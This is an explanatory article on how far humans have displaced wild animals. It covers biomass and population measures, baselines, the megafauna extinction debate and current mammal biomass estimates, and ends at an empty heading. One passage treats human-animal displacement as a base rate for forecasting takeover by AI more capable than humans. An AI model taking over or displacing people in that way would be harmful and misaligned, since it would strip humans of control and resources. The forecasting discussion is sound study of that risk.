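# How far humans have displaced wild animals and their habitats: the measurements and their use as a base rate

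## What counts as displacement and how it can be measured

Wild animals are displaced when they lose numbers, range or resources to humans, or to the animals and crops that humans keep. A hunter can displace deer by killing the last ones in a valley, and a farmer can displace them without killing any by ploughing the meadow where they grazed. Humans have displaced animals by hunting for tens of thousands of years and by farming for about 11,000. Ecologists and conservation bodies have measured the result in several ways, and forecasters have lately used those measurements as evidence of what tends to happen to weaker species when a far more capable one arrives.

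No single number covers every kind of displacement. In *Biodiversity isn't measured in tons*, a review for newcomers to wildlife monitoring on farmland, Bhalla and Loring (2026) warn that any one indicator can mislead on its own. Most of the literature on displacement relies on four indicators: the weight of animals, the land and resources humans have taken, population sizes, and the number of species lost.

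### The four quantities

Biomass is the total weight of a group of living things. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the number of individuals by their average weight, which is easy to do for humans. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) multiplies 7.95 billion people by an average of 50 kg, children included, to get about 398 million tonnes (Mt). This is wet biomass, the weight of the living body. Some papers instead give the weight of carbon, which is about one sixth as much.

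Animals are better compared by total weight than by number because small animals dominate any count. Rodents and bats make up over 90% of wild mammals by number, according to Our World in Data. Weight is a better guide to how much food and space a group uses, but it gives large animals more influence on the total. A five-tonne elephant counts for as much as 250,000 mice of 20 grams each, and a rare small species can vanish with almost no effect on the total.

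The second quantity, land and resources taken, measures what humans have gained rather than what happened to the animals. It can be an area (fields, pasture, towns) or a share of the year's plant growth. Such measures can understate or overstate the loss of wildlife. Bhalla and Loring describe a tree-planted farm sprayed with pesticide, which scores well on habitat structure even though its insects, and the animals that eat them, are gone. Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, point to parts of East Africa where wild herds and herders' livestock share the same land, so land in human use is not always lost to wild animals.

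Population size is the most direct measure, but it is expensive to collect because people have to count the animals repeatedly. A record that a species is present does not show whether there are ten animals or ten thousand. The Living Planet Index, the best-known summary of population counts, averages the proportional changes in monitored vertebrate populations.

The last quantity, species lost, is the easiest to understand and the slowest to move.

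### A worked example

A hypothetical species of grazing animal lives in herds. It starts with a million members, each weighing 100 kg, spread over 500,000 square kilometres in fifty separate populations. Hunters and farmers reduce it to a thousand animals in one valley.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | −99.9% |
| Biomass | 100,000 tonnes | 100 tonnes | −99.9% |
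| Range | 500,000 km² | 5,000 km² | −99% |
| Separate populations | 50 | 1 | 49 lost |
| Species extinct | 0 | 0 | none |

By the first four lines this is a catastrophe. By the last, nothing has happened.

Dirzo, Ceballos and Ehrlich (2022), in *Circling the drain*, describe real declines in much the same way, as a sequence of stages. A species begins with many healthy populations. Some of them shrink, then fall below the size at which they can sustain themselves, then disappear, and the species' range contracts around the survivors. The species enters the extinction count only when its last population disappears. Just before then, it may consist of a few animals in a few places, with no realistic chance of survival, and still count as not extinct. Dirzo and colleagues conclude that the public and many scientists are wrong to focus on the loss of species, because the loss of populations is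 what matters for how ecosystems work and is far more advanced.

A study of the Caatinga, the dry forest of north-eastern Brazil, describes a case similar to the invented herd. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compares the medium-sized and large mammals living at 73 sites with those that models of past distribution place there. The combined body mass of the species at a site had fallen from about 390 kg to 90 kg on average, and 37 of 51 species had lost more than half of the area where they once occurred. The body-mass figure adds up the weights of the species present, regardless of how many animals each one has. It therefore drops when a species disappears from a site but not when the species only becomes scarce, so the true loss of animals may well be larger. The gap between the loss of animals and the loss of species is starker at sea. Nautilus'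 *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025), a press account of a reconstruction of mammal biomass since 1850, reports a fall of some 70% in the weight of wild marine mammals, with only about 2% of their species recorded as extinct.

The extinction count is still worth keeping because an extinct species does not come back on any timescale that matters to humans. A population of a thousand animals can grow back to a million if people let it, and the marine mammals did begin to recover after the International Whaling Commission's moratorium of 1986. However, the count lags behind events because a population can be past saving for years or decades before its last member dies, a delay that ecologists call extinction debt.

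### Extinct, locally extinct and threatened

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the most widely used register of extinction risk. Under the definitions of IUCN (2001), a species is Extinct when there is no reasonable doubt that its last individual has died, and assessors presume this only after exhaustive surveys throughout its historic range have found nothing. A species is Extinct in the Wild if it survives only in captivity, in cultivation or in a naturalised population well outside its past range. If the last thousand animals of the invented herd died but a zoo kept forty, the species would therefore be Extinct in the Wild. The strict standard of proof for Extinct reduces the risk of listing a species that is merely hard to find, but it also makes the official count of extinctions lag behind the real number.

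Local extinction is the disappearance of a species from one place while it survives elsewhere. In its glossary entry *extinction*, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES distinguishes this from regional extinction, where every population in a country, continent or ocean has disappeared, and from global extinction. IPBES also defines a species as functionally extinct once it is too rare to play its former part in the ecosystem, even if some individuals survive. The invented herd has gone through 49 local extinctions and is arguably functionally extinct across 99% of its old range.

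A threatened species is one that the Red List classes as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. These categories are nested, so a species that qualifies as Critically Endangered also meets the criteria for Endangered and Vulnerable (IUCN 2012). In *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026) report that 48,646 of the 172,620 species assessed by 2025 were threatened, or 28%. This percentage is not a reliable estimate for all species, because assessors have covered only a tiny fraction of fungi and of insects and their relatives.

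The category measures how likely a species is to disappear from here on, not how much it has already lost. Assessors consider past decline, but only over a window scaled to the species' generation length. Suppose the invented herd crashed two centuries ago and has held steady at a thousand ever since. The decline would fall outside the window, and the herd's listing would depend on its small numbers and small range. A species can also be threatened after losing very little, if it only ever lived on one small island and something new now endangers it there.

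### The choice of baseline

Measuring a loss requires a baseline, which is a past date or state to compare against. Three baselines are common in this literature.

The earliest baseline is the world before humans spread out of Africa, often dated to around 100,000 years ago. Estimates of the original weight of land mammals start there, as do most accounts of the disappearance of large animals. Nobody counted animals then, so the figures come from fossils and from models of how many animals a landscape could feed. The second baseline is 1850, before most industrial whaling and the great expansion of livestock. The mammal reconstruction that Nautilus describes starts there. The third is 1970, when the Living Planet Index begins. Extinction counts commonly start at 1500. Figures for land have no standard start and may go back to the beginning of farming.

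The choice of baseline date can greatly change the measured loss. Suppose a herd had a million members before humans arrived, 20,000 in 1850, 2,000 in 1970 and 1,000 today. Its loss is correctly given as 99.9%, 95% or 50%, depending on which of the three earlier dates is the baseline.

Researchers use recent baselines mainly because that is when the data start. Mihoub, Henle and colleagues (2017), in *Setting temporal baselines for biodiversity*, checked this for Europe, which has some of the oldest and most intensive wildlife monitoring in the world. Only about one monitoring scheme in eight began before 1950, and half began in 1990 or later. By then, most of the pressures on wildlife they tracked had passed half their present strength, or had peaked and eased. A trend based on such a scheme omits earlier changes, so Mihoub and colleagues conclude that it will understate the full human impact.

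Memory has the same weakness, because each generation tends to take the nature it grew up with as normal, a habit known as shifting baselines. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* gives the example of New Zealand snapper, where young fish are missing from nursery grounds that people regard as healthy. This puzzles only those who never knew the grounds in better condition. *Historical ecology reveals the “surprising” direction and extent of shifting baselines*, a study of the Florida manatee, notes that baselines can also shift in the opposite direction. Single years are also risky baselines because some populations normally fluctuate by orders of magnitude, so a baseline taken at a peak will make a normal trough look like a collapse.

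### Replacement and addition

Livestock now outweigh wild animals, and two different processes may explain this. One is replacement, in which humans and their animals take over what wild animals used to hold. The other is addition, in which farming creates animal mass that did not exist before.

If ranchers clear the invented herd of 100,000 tonnes of wild grazers off the plain and put 100,000 tonnes of cattle on the same grass, the cattle are a replacement. If the ranchers then irrigate, fertilise and bring in feed until the plain carries 500,000 tonnes of cattle, the other 400,000 tonnes are an addition, because they did not take the place of any wild animals.

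The distinction matters most for figures given as shares. If the herd kept its 100,000 tonnes while farmers elsewhere raised 1.9 million tonnes of cattle on land the herd had never used, the herd's share of the total would fall from 100% to 5%. A reader who saw only the share would assume that most of the herd had been killed. Wild mammals make up about 5% of the world's mammal biomass today. Their total weight has also fallen, but the 5% alone doesn't prove that.

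Our World in Data interprets the change in mammal biomass as more addition than replacement. Wild mammals declined, but the total weight of mammals rose several times over because people brought in energy that wild animals never had, through fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, fast-growing crops, and cleared land stocked more densely than it would be naturally.

Manzano and colleagues dispute the starting figure, putting the natural weight of the world's large plant-eaters at about 700 Mt rather than the older, much-cited estimate of about 200 Mt. On their figure, today's livestock outweigh the old wild herds by only a fraction, and most of the change looks like livestock replacing wild animals. Their total assumes 10 tonnes of animals per square kilometre across some 62 million square kilometres of open country. They base that density on African reserves, the historical bison range and similar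 places, so the estimate depends heavily on how typical those places were. If they are right, farming has added less animal weight than people think, but wild animals have also lost far more, because their original total was much higher.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and it serves as the starting point of a forecast. The rate depends on how the outcome is defined. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. With a threshold of 10% of the population, the same history gives a rate of 0.2% a year.

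The best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it for the particulars, according to a finding by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner that Freitas-Groff (2023) cites in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. Nobody has observed artificial intelligence more capable than humans, so Freitas-Groff looks for classes of past events that resemble its arrival. One is the arrival of a species far more intelligent than those already present. This is a case of capability asymmetry, a large difference between two kinds of beings in the power to shape the world to their ends. The best-documented case is humans and wild animals, which people who worry about advanced AI often use as an analogy. We can test that analogy against evidence by estimating a base rate, which means asking how many of the species that met humans died out and how much the rest lost.

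Freitas-Groff estimates the share of species that go extinct separately from the share of resources that the newcomer takes. The estimates need to be separate because animals can survive, as the invented herd does, and still lose nearly all their resources.

The standard objection is that people can choose a reference class to suit their conclusion, which turns debate into what critics call "reference-class tennis." Freitas-Groff partly agrees, but replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that using them at least shows which comparison a forecast depends on. In his results, AI looks more worrying the more weight a forecaster gives to the fate of animals under humans. A commenter on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* proposed a narrower class consisting of the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared, because they competed with *Homo sapiens* for the same things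 much more directly than mammoths or lions did. Freitas-Groff agreed that this was a good comparison and gave the species class more weight as a result, though he thought the rate for those other humans was very unclear.

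## The loss of large animals as humans spread across the world

Giant mammals once lived on every habitable continent. North America had mammoths and mastodons, South America had giant ground sloths, and Australia had a marsupial that weighed over a tonne. Most of these animals disappeared within the last 50,000 years or so, while modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) were spreading across the world. Palaeontologists call large animals, usually those over about 44 kg, megafauna, and call these losses the late Quaternary extinctions, after the geological period. If people caused the extinctions, they are the earliest large case of displacement on record. Researchers have debated for two centuries whether people did, and the main alternative explanation is climate change.

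### How many species disappeared

About half of all mammal species above 44 kg died out between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, according to Barnosky (2008), in *Megafauna biomass tradeoff as a driver of Quaternary and future extinctions*. So did two thirds of the genera, which are groups of closely related species. The share lost can be higher for genera than for species when the losses fall mainly on genera with few species, even though a genus survives as long as one of its species does.

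Later tallies use other size limits and periods. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) counted continental mammals of 10 kg or more, including species that died out on one continent but survived on another. In *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) counted mammals of every size. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the dispute and gives a separate figure for plant-eaters of a tonne or more.

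| Tally | Animals counted | Period | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnosky | Mammals above 44 kg | About 50,000 to 3,000 years ago | Half of species, two thirds of genera |
| Sandom and colleagues | Continental mammals of 10 kg or more | 132,000 to 1,000 years ago | 177 species, 154 of them 44 kg or more |
| Svenning and colleagues | Plant-eating land mammals of 1,000 kg or more | Late Quaternary, up to AD 1000 | 46 of 57 species (81%) |
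| Andermann and colleagues | All mammals | 126,000 years ago to the present | 351 of 6,065 species (6%) |

These figures are compatible because the share lost falls from 81% to 6% as the count includes smaller animals. Whether humans wiped out "most" or "few" mammals therefore depends heavily on which mammals are counted. The 6% also includes 80 species that have died out since 1500.

Lister (2011), in *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*, objects to calling the late Quaternary losses a mass extinction because they were much narrower than earlier ones. The Late Permian extinction killed an estimated 90% of species and the one that ended the age of dinosaurs killed an estimated 75%, and both affected plants and animals on land, in fresh water and at sea. Beyond large mammals, the late Quaternary losses were mostly large birds and reptiles, along with some animals that depended on megafauna,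 such as big scavenging birds and dung beetles.

### The record by continent

In the table below, the arrival dates for Australia and the Americas and the last column come from Andermann and colleagues. The other dates come from Svenning and colleagues, and the counts of large species (10 kg or more) come from Sandom and colleagues.

| Region | Arrival of modern humans (years ago) | Main losses of large mammals (years ago) | Large species lost | Mammals of all sizes lost |
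|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Evolved there | Scattered | 18 | 15 of 1,027 (1.5%) |
| Eurasia | By 45,000 in northern Siberia and north of the Alps | 60,000 to 5,000 | Asia 38, Europe 19 | 31 of 1,268 (2.4%) |
| Australia and New Guinea | 65,000 to 44,000 | 60,000 to 40,000 | 26 | 62 of 513 (12%) |
| North America | 24,000 to 12,000 | From 20,000–15,000 until as late as 7,000–5,000 | 43 | 40 of 595 (7%) |
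| South America | 24,000 to 12,000 | From 20,000–15,000 until as late as 7,000–5,000 | 62 | 54 of 1,055 (5%) |

The last column covers only species confined to one region, which is why South America's total there is lower than its count of large species. It also runs to the present, so the Australian figure includes a burst of losses in the past few centuries.

Africa had the mildest losses. No country south of the Sahara lost more than 13% of its large mammals, although the continent lost species of elephant, giant buffalo and giant warthog. Sandom and colleagues mention several possible reasons. African animals may have had time to adapt to human hunters, the most vulnerable species may have died out earlier, or disease may have kept human numbers down.

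Losses in Eurasia were less uniform. Southern Asia's losses resembled Africa's, while western Europe lost a large part of its megafauna. The losses were also drawn out. In parts of Siberia, the woolly mammoth survived until the middle of the Holocene, the mild period that began 11,700 years ago.

According to Svenning and colleagues, Australia lost every land species of 50 kg or more, including several giant relatives of the wombat. The dates are hard to determine because they lie near or beyond the limit of radiocarbon dating, about 50,000 years. Given the date ranges in the table, people and megafauna could have overlapped for as long as 25,000 years or hardly at all.

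The Americas lost the most species. All their elephant relatives disappeared, along with the ground sloths, wild horses and glyptodonts, which were giant armoured relatives of armadillos. California lost 21 large species, 53% of its total. Uruguay lost 78%, the highest share of the 229 countries and regions that Sandom and colleagues compared. Even with small mammals included, *Quantifying the Extent of North American Mammal Extinction* puts the fall in the number of mammal species at 15% to 42%, depending on the part of North America.

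### Madagascar and other islands

Islands mostly lost their large animals later than the continents, and at widely different dates. Svenning and colleagues date the losses to about 7,500 years ago on Sardinia, 4,000 in the Antilles, 3,000 on New Caledonia, 1,000 on Madagascar and 600 in New Zealand, where the lost species included the moa, giant flightless birds. All these dates fall within the Holocene, when the climate was stable compared with the preceding ice age, so a worldwide change in climate explains the losses poorly.

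Madagascar shows how long the process could take. People first reached it between 10,000 and 4,000 years ago, according to the estimates that Andermann and colleagues use, and the extinction rate of its mammals rose between about 4,700 and 1,400 years ago. Its large animals, including the elephant birds, were gone by about 1,000 years ago, somewhere between 3,000 and 9,000 years after people arrived. Researchers still dispute the arrival date, but even on the shortest estimate the losses were far from sudden.

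A gap of thousands of years between human arrival and the extinctions suggests that people's later actions and numbers mattered more than the arrival itself. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, notes that researchers have lately paid more attention to indirect pressures such as habitat destruction, fire and competition with livestock. Almost all the island studies in the review attribute the extinctions to people, but a few also cite climate as a factor, particularly on Madagascar.

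The link between human arrival and extinction is less clear in the Caribbean. The region lost 47 of its 92 mammal species, the worst loss of any region that Andermann and colleagues examined. They estimate that the first wave of extinctions began between 15,400 and 5,300 years ago, and people arrived between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago. Because these ranges overlap, people could have caused the first wave, but it is uncertain whether they arrived before it began.

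### Why light hunting can be enough

Whether prehistoric hunters were too few to exterminate whole species, as a common objection to the human explanation holds, depends on how fast the animals bred. Large mammals generally have few young and wait years between births, so their populations can grow too slowly to make up for even light hunting.

Two hypothetical populations each have 1,000 animals, including 300 females of breeding age. Each of these females bears one calf every four years in the first population and one every year in the second. Animals in the second population also die younger, so more of them die naturally each year. Hunters kill 40 animals a year from each population, or about one every nine days.

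| Per year | Slow breeders | Fast breeders |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 75 | 300 |
| Natural deaths | 50 | 200 |
| Animals killed by hunters | 40 | 40 |
| Net change | −15 | +60 |

The same hunting that the fast breeders easily withstand makes the slow breeders decline. If the hunters go on killing 40 a year, the last slow breeder dies after about 40 years. If they instead kill 4% of the remaining animals each year, the population shrinks by 1.5% a year, halves every 46 years and disappears after about 450 years. Hunters can cause either extinction without intending to, and in the second case no one lives long enough to see more than part of the decline.

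In some ways, real populations withstand hunting better than the example suggests. Animals may breed faster when fewer of them share the food, and hunters may turn to other prey when one kind becomes rare. The number of slow breeders in the example would not fall if hunters took no more than 25 a year per thousand animals.

Many early hunter-gatherers ate plants, small game and fish as well as large animals. This varied diet could have made them more dangerous to a rare species, though sceptics cite it as evidence that they were not specialised big-game hunters. A predator that lives on one kind of prey declines when that prey becomes scarce, but people with plenty of other food could stay numerous and still kill the occasional mammoth they came across.

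The arithmetic also shows how humans could have caused the extinctions slowly. Paul Martin, who revived the human explanation in the 1960s, argued that hunters swept through North America and wiped out its megafauna very quickly, a version later nicknamed "blitzkrieg." Svenning and colleagues firmly blame people but reject that version as inadequate. Sites where people killed megafauna in South America span about 10,000 years, and many species overlapped with humans for millennia.

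### Testing people against climate

The climate changed greatly while the megafauna were disappearing. The last ice age was at its coldest around 21,000 years ago, and the warming that followed was interrupted by reversals such as the Younger Dryas, a cold spell that began about 12,900 years ago. Researchers therefore look for evidence that would separate the effects of climate from those of humans.

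Cold and warm periods have alternated roughly every 100,000 years for about a million years. Svenning and colleagues point out that several of the earlier cold periods had larger ice sheets than the last one and similarly abrupt swings in temperature. Some caused regional extinctions, including of trees in Europe and molluscs in the Atlantic, but the large mammals survived. Elephants and their relatives had lived continuously in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they disappeared. This is the hardest fact for a purely climatic explanation to account for, because something about the last cycle would have to have made it deadly to large animals when the earlier ones were not.

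Researchers can also compare the timing of declines with the timing of climate shifts at a single site. A fungus called *Sporormiella* grows on the dung of large plant-eaters, and its spores settle in lake mud. When a mud core shows a drop in spores, it indicates that large animals became scarcer. In eastern North America the spores declined before the cold spell known as the Younger Dryas, so the cold spell can't have started the collapse there. At a site in north-eastern Australia the decline came about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was stable. The evidence is less clear in south-eastern Brazil, where the decline ran from 15,000 to 11,000 years ago and overlapped with a shift to wetter conditions, and at one of two sites in the Peruvian Andes, where there was a similar overlap.

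Another test uses the bias towards large bodies. *Body size downgrading of mammals over the late Quaternary* (Smith, Elliott Smith and colleagues, 2018) compared the extinctions of the last 125,000 years with the mammal fossil record of the last 65 million years. The study divided the recent extinctions into intervals that matched stages in the spread of humans and their relatives. For each interval, it used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of extinction changed with body mass.

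On every continent, large mammals were more likely to die out than small ones, and the species that died out were typically a hundred to a thousand times heavier than those that survived. Smith and colleagues found no earlier interval with so strong a bias toward losing large mammals. Large mammals were also no more vulnerable than small ones when temperatures changed most. In North America, the average mass of a land mammal species, excluding bats, fell from 98.0 to 7.6 kg.

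This is good evidence that the late Quaternary was unusual, but only indirect evidence of hunting. We would expect this bias if people hunted slow-breeding animals, but other lasting pressures could also affect slow breeders most. The older fossils are also grouped into million-year blocks, which could obscure a short burst of large-animal extinctions.

Sandom and colleagues instead compared 229 countries and regions. They calculated the share of large mammals lost in each and grouped the regions by human history. Humans evolved in sub-Saharan Africa. Earlier human relatives lived in most of Eurasia before modern humans arrived. Modern humans were the first humans of any kind in Australia and the Americas. The researchers measured climate change as the difference in temperature and rainfall between the coldest part of the last ice age and today.

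Human history on its own accounted for 64% of the variation in losses between regions. The best model using only climate accounted for 20%, and adding climate to human history improved the fit only slightly. South America and sub-Saharan Africa had similar climate changes but opposite outcomes, which is hard to explain by climate.

The 64% calls for some caution. Neighbouring countries share many of the same animals, so they are not 229 separate tests. Sandom and colleagues corrected for this and still found a strong effect of human history. But the three kinds of human history largely follow the continents, so the 64% could include the effects of anything else that sets Africa apart from Australia and the Americas. A statistical correction cannot solve this second problem.

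Andermann and colleagues simulated how many of the 6,065 mammal species alive 126,000 years ago would remain if the extinction rate had followed either human population or global temperature. They then compared each result with the actual losses. The human population model was 96% accurate and the temperature model 64%. A model with a constant extinction rate was 59% accurate, which was not significantly different from the temperature model.

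The study also estimated when extinction rates rose. In North America, the rise came between 21,000 and 11,000 years ago, close to the time people arrived. The range for South America, 35,000 to 8,000 years ago, is too wide to show whether the rise coincided with people's arrival. In Australia, an early rise between 65,000 and 44,000 years ago matches the arrival of people well, but it appears in only one of the two models that the data supported.

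A high accuracy score does not prove that humans caused the extinctions. Human numbers and extinctions both rose late and steeply, so other quantities that grew in the same way would also score well. The climate test is also crude because it applies a single global temperature curve to every region. Andermann and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the curve captures the large swings that all regions shared.

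Faurby worked on both the Sandom and Andermann papers, and Svenning worked on the Sandom paper before leading the 2024 review. Because of this overlap, agreement among these works should count for somewhat less than agreement among unconnected teams.

### The case for climate

The case for climate as a cause of the extinctions is strongest in northern Eurasia. The woolly mammoth and woolly rhinoceros lived mainly on a cold, dry grassland called the mammoth steppe, which gave way to other vegetation as the ice age ended. Models of the mammoth's past range indicate that the area with a suitable climate shrank severely. Eurasia is also the only place where Sandom and colleagues found that regions with larger temperature changes lost more species.

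Sandom and colleagues offer a different explanation, that earlier human relatives could not easily live in the coldest parts of Eurasia, so large animals there may have been safe until modern humans arrived. Regions with big temperature changes would then have had more species left to lose. Svenning and colleagues add that the range models have a built-in problem, because they estimate what climate a mammoth could tolerate from where mammoths lived, and people may already have driven mammoths out of warmer places. Cold-adapted northern animals were also only a few of the 134 land mammal species of 100 kg or more that died out. Most of the others lived in temperate or tropical regions.

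These replies weaken the case that climate caused the extinctions worldwide, but they are weaker evidence that the loss of the steppe did not harm mammoths.

Many researchers think a changing climate weakened animal populations and people then drove them to extinction. *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* (2012) compared the timing of extinctions with climate and human arrival on five landmasses, and found that models with both causes fitted best. The result held when the dates and climate data were varied within their uncertainties. But Andermann and colleagues found that their combined model did no better than one based on human population alone.

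Sandom and colleagues object that if climate stress made animals easier to wipe out, its effect should be strongest where animals met humans for the first time, yet they found no climate effect in those regions. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that climate and humans had a combined effect worldwide. However, a measure that compares the ice age climate with today's could miss a shorter or more local stress, such as a drought of a few centuries.

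In Australia the argument is mostly about dates. The continent had been drying for hundreds of thousands of years, and some researchers argue that many species were gone before people came. They also point out that no site found there clearly shows people killing megafauna. Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016), in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, and van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction*, rejected climate as the main cause.

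The last known fossil of a species is almost never from its last surviving animal. Fossils are rare, so a species with few of them can seem to vanish thousands of years before it did. If a species' last known fossil dates from before people arrived, that is therefore only weak evidence that it died out before then. The scarcity of fossils also makes it hard to prove that people were responsible for an extinction.

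Researchers still disagree about whether humans or climate was the main cause of the extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* covers 360 papers, of which 82 name humans as the main cause, 82 name climate and 71 name both. About a third name no main cause. Opinion differs widely by discipline. In ecology journals, 36% of papers blame people and 17% blame climate. In journals of Quaternary science, which studies the recent geological past, 15% blame people and 31% blame climate. Most archaeology papers propose no main cause.

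Studies of Eurasia and the Arctic mostly support climate as the cause of the extinctions, while global studies overwhelmingly support people as the cause. Because the studies differ in scope, equal numbers of papers on each side do not mean that the evidence is evenly balanced. A paper can be right about one northern species without explaining why South America lost so many. People are the more convincing main cause of the worldwide pattern, because the animals had survived earlier ice ages and the extinctions on islands happened at staggered dates. It is still unclear how much climate contributed, especially in the north.

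The species that survived seem to have declined as well. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* estimates past population sizes for 139 living species from their genomes, since a population that was once small leaves less genetic variation. It reports declines in 91% of the species, with the largest animals declining most, and attributes the declines to the spread of *Homo sapiens* rather than to climate. This explanation fits the Americas poorly, however, because declines were widespread on every landmass by 32,000 years ago, several thousand years before the earliest date for human arrival there in the table above.

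## What the world's wild mammals weigh today

Wild mammals weigh about 60 million tonnes (Mt) in total, roughly 20 Mt on land and 40 Mt at sea. Livestock weigh about 630 Mt and humans about 390 Mt. These figures come from *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023), and Our World in Data bases its published shares of mammal biomass on them.

The evidence is much better for the weight of humans and livestock than for that of wild mammals. Governments count people and farm animals, so their total weight follows fairly directly from official statistics. Nobody has counted most wild mammals, and almost half of the estimated weight of wild land mammals comes from a statistical model.

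### From head counts to tonnes

Greenspoon and colleagues first gathered estimates of the world populations of 392 land mammal species. They took 382 of these from the Red List. It had no total for the other ten, including the white-tailed deer, but the researchers suspected that these species were large and widespread enough to matter, so they used other sources. The 392 species make up only about 6% of land mammal species, but many are large, and together they weigh about 12 Mt.

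To get a species' average body mass, the researchers assumed that 60% of the animals were adults and that a young animal weighed half as much as an adult:

average mass = 0.6 × adult mass + 0.4 × (adult mass ÷ 2) = 0.8 × adult mass

A species whose adults weigh 100 kg therefore averages 80 kg per animal.

Another 4,413 land species had no world population estimate, so the researchers predicted one for each. They divided the population of each counted species by the size of its range to get an average density, in animals per square kilometre. They then trained a machine-learning model (support vector regression) to predict density from a species' body mass, range size, taxonomic order, position in the food chain and Red List category. For species under 1 kg they left out range size, because the counted species included too few small, widespread ones to train the model.

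Suppose the model predicts 0.4 animals per square kilometre for an uncounted antelope that has 100,000 square kilometres of suitable habitat. This gives a population of 40,000. If adults weigh 50 kg, the average animal weighs 40 kg and the species weighs 1,600 tonnes.

A prediction for a single species can be far off. Greenspoon and colleagues tested the model by repeatedly leaving out a tenth of the counted species and predicting their densities from the rest. The main model's typical error corresponds to a factor of about 5.5, so the invented antelope species could easily weigh 300 tonnes or 9,000 tonnes in total. For the version without range size, the factor is about 10.

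Errors of this size also affect the total. The model predicts the logarithm of density, and converting that directly back into a density gives a middle value, not an average. The average is higher, because a species five times as common as predicted adds more weight than a species five times as rare takes away. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula:

average density = exp(μ + σ²/2)

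Here μ is the predicted logarithm and σ is the model's typical error on the logarithmic scale, which is 1.7 for the main model and 2.3 for the small-animal version. The formula therefore multiplies the middle estimate by about 4 in the main model and about 14 in the small-animal version. The modelled part of the total depends heavily on whether the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, as the formula assumes.

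The 4,413 modelled species came to about 10 Mt, which brought the land total to 22 Mt, rounded to 20 Mt. The total leaves out some 1,500 more land species because they had no usable range data, but they are probably too rare to change it much. It also excludes the house mouse and the two common rats, which live largely off humans.

Marine mammals weigh about 39 Mt in total. This figure did not require a model because world population estimates exist for 72 of the 121 species considered, and partial counts exist for another 23.

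For each counted species, the researchers assumed that the true population could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. For the modelled species, they ran the model 1,000 times on randomly resampled data to see how much the results varied. They then added up the low ends and the high ends separately, which gave 95% intervals of 13 to 38 Mt on land and 20 to 80 Mt at sea. This method is deliberately cautious, because if the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out and the intervals for the totals would be narrower.

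### Wild mammals' share of the total

Humans and livestock together weigh 1,020 Mt. The table adds the wild mammals to that figure and calculates their share.

| Comparison | Wild mammals (Mt) | Wild mammals, humans and livestock (Mt) | Wild share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and sea | 60 | 1,080 | 5.6% |
| Land only | 20 | 1,040 | 1.9% |
| Land only, low end of interval | 13 | 1,033 | 1.3% |
| Land only, high end of interval | 38 | 1,058 | 3.6% |

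The high estimate for the mass of wild land mammals is almost three times the low one, but using one instead of the other changes wild mammals' share of total mammal mass by little more than two percentage points, because humans and their livestock weigh so much more. For every person, there are about 3 kg of wild land mammals and 80 kg of livestock.

Our World in Data argues that wild mammals would make up far less than 10% of total mammal biomass under any reasonable assumptions. That is almost certainly right for land. But if marine mammals are included, and the wild land and marine totals are both at the top of their intervals, wild mammals would weigh 118 Mt out of 1,138 Mt, or 10.4%. That combination is unlikely, but its possibility makes the share for land and sea together less certain than the share for land alone.

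The published shares of 5% and 6% differ because of pets and rounding. Our World in Data counts pets as well as livestock, which lowers the wild share to about 5.5%, and it reports this as 5%. The world's dogs alone weigh about 20 Mt, as much as all wild land mammals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a reconstruction by the same research group, puts humans and domesticated mammals at about 1,100 Mt. If 60 Mt of wild mammals were added to that, the wild share would be 5.2%.

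### Why an earlier estimate gave 4%

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) is the source of an often-quoted figure of 4% for wild mammals' share of the combined biomass of wild mammals, humans and livestock. It estimated the biomass of every major group of living things, measured by carbon content because water content varies so much between organisms such as trees and jellyfish. Its estimates were 0.007 billion tonnes of carbon for wild mammals, 0.06 billion for humans and 0.1 billion for livestock, which makes the wild share 0.007 out of 0.167, or 4.2%.

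The change from carbon to body weight does not explain the difference. The conversion factor is about six for both a cow and a moose, so converting does not change the shares.

| Group | Bar-On and colleagues, converted to body weight (Mt) | Greenspoon and colleagues (Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 18 | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 24 | 40 |
| Humans | 360 | 390 |
| Livestock | 600 | 630 |

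The two estimates differ mainly in their figures for marine mammals. Replacing the older marine figure with the newer 40 Mt raises the share of wild mammals in the 2018 estimate from 4.2% to 5.7%. On land, both estimates give a share just under 2%, but they are not independent because Bar-On and Milo worked on both. The older marine figure falls within the newer interval of 20 to 80 Mt, so the rise from 4% to 6% is not evidence that whales recovered between 2018 and 2023.

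### Deer, boar and whales

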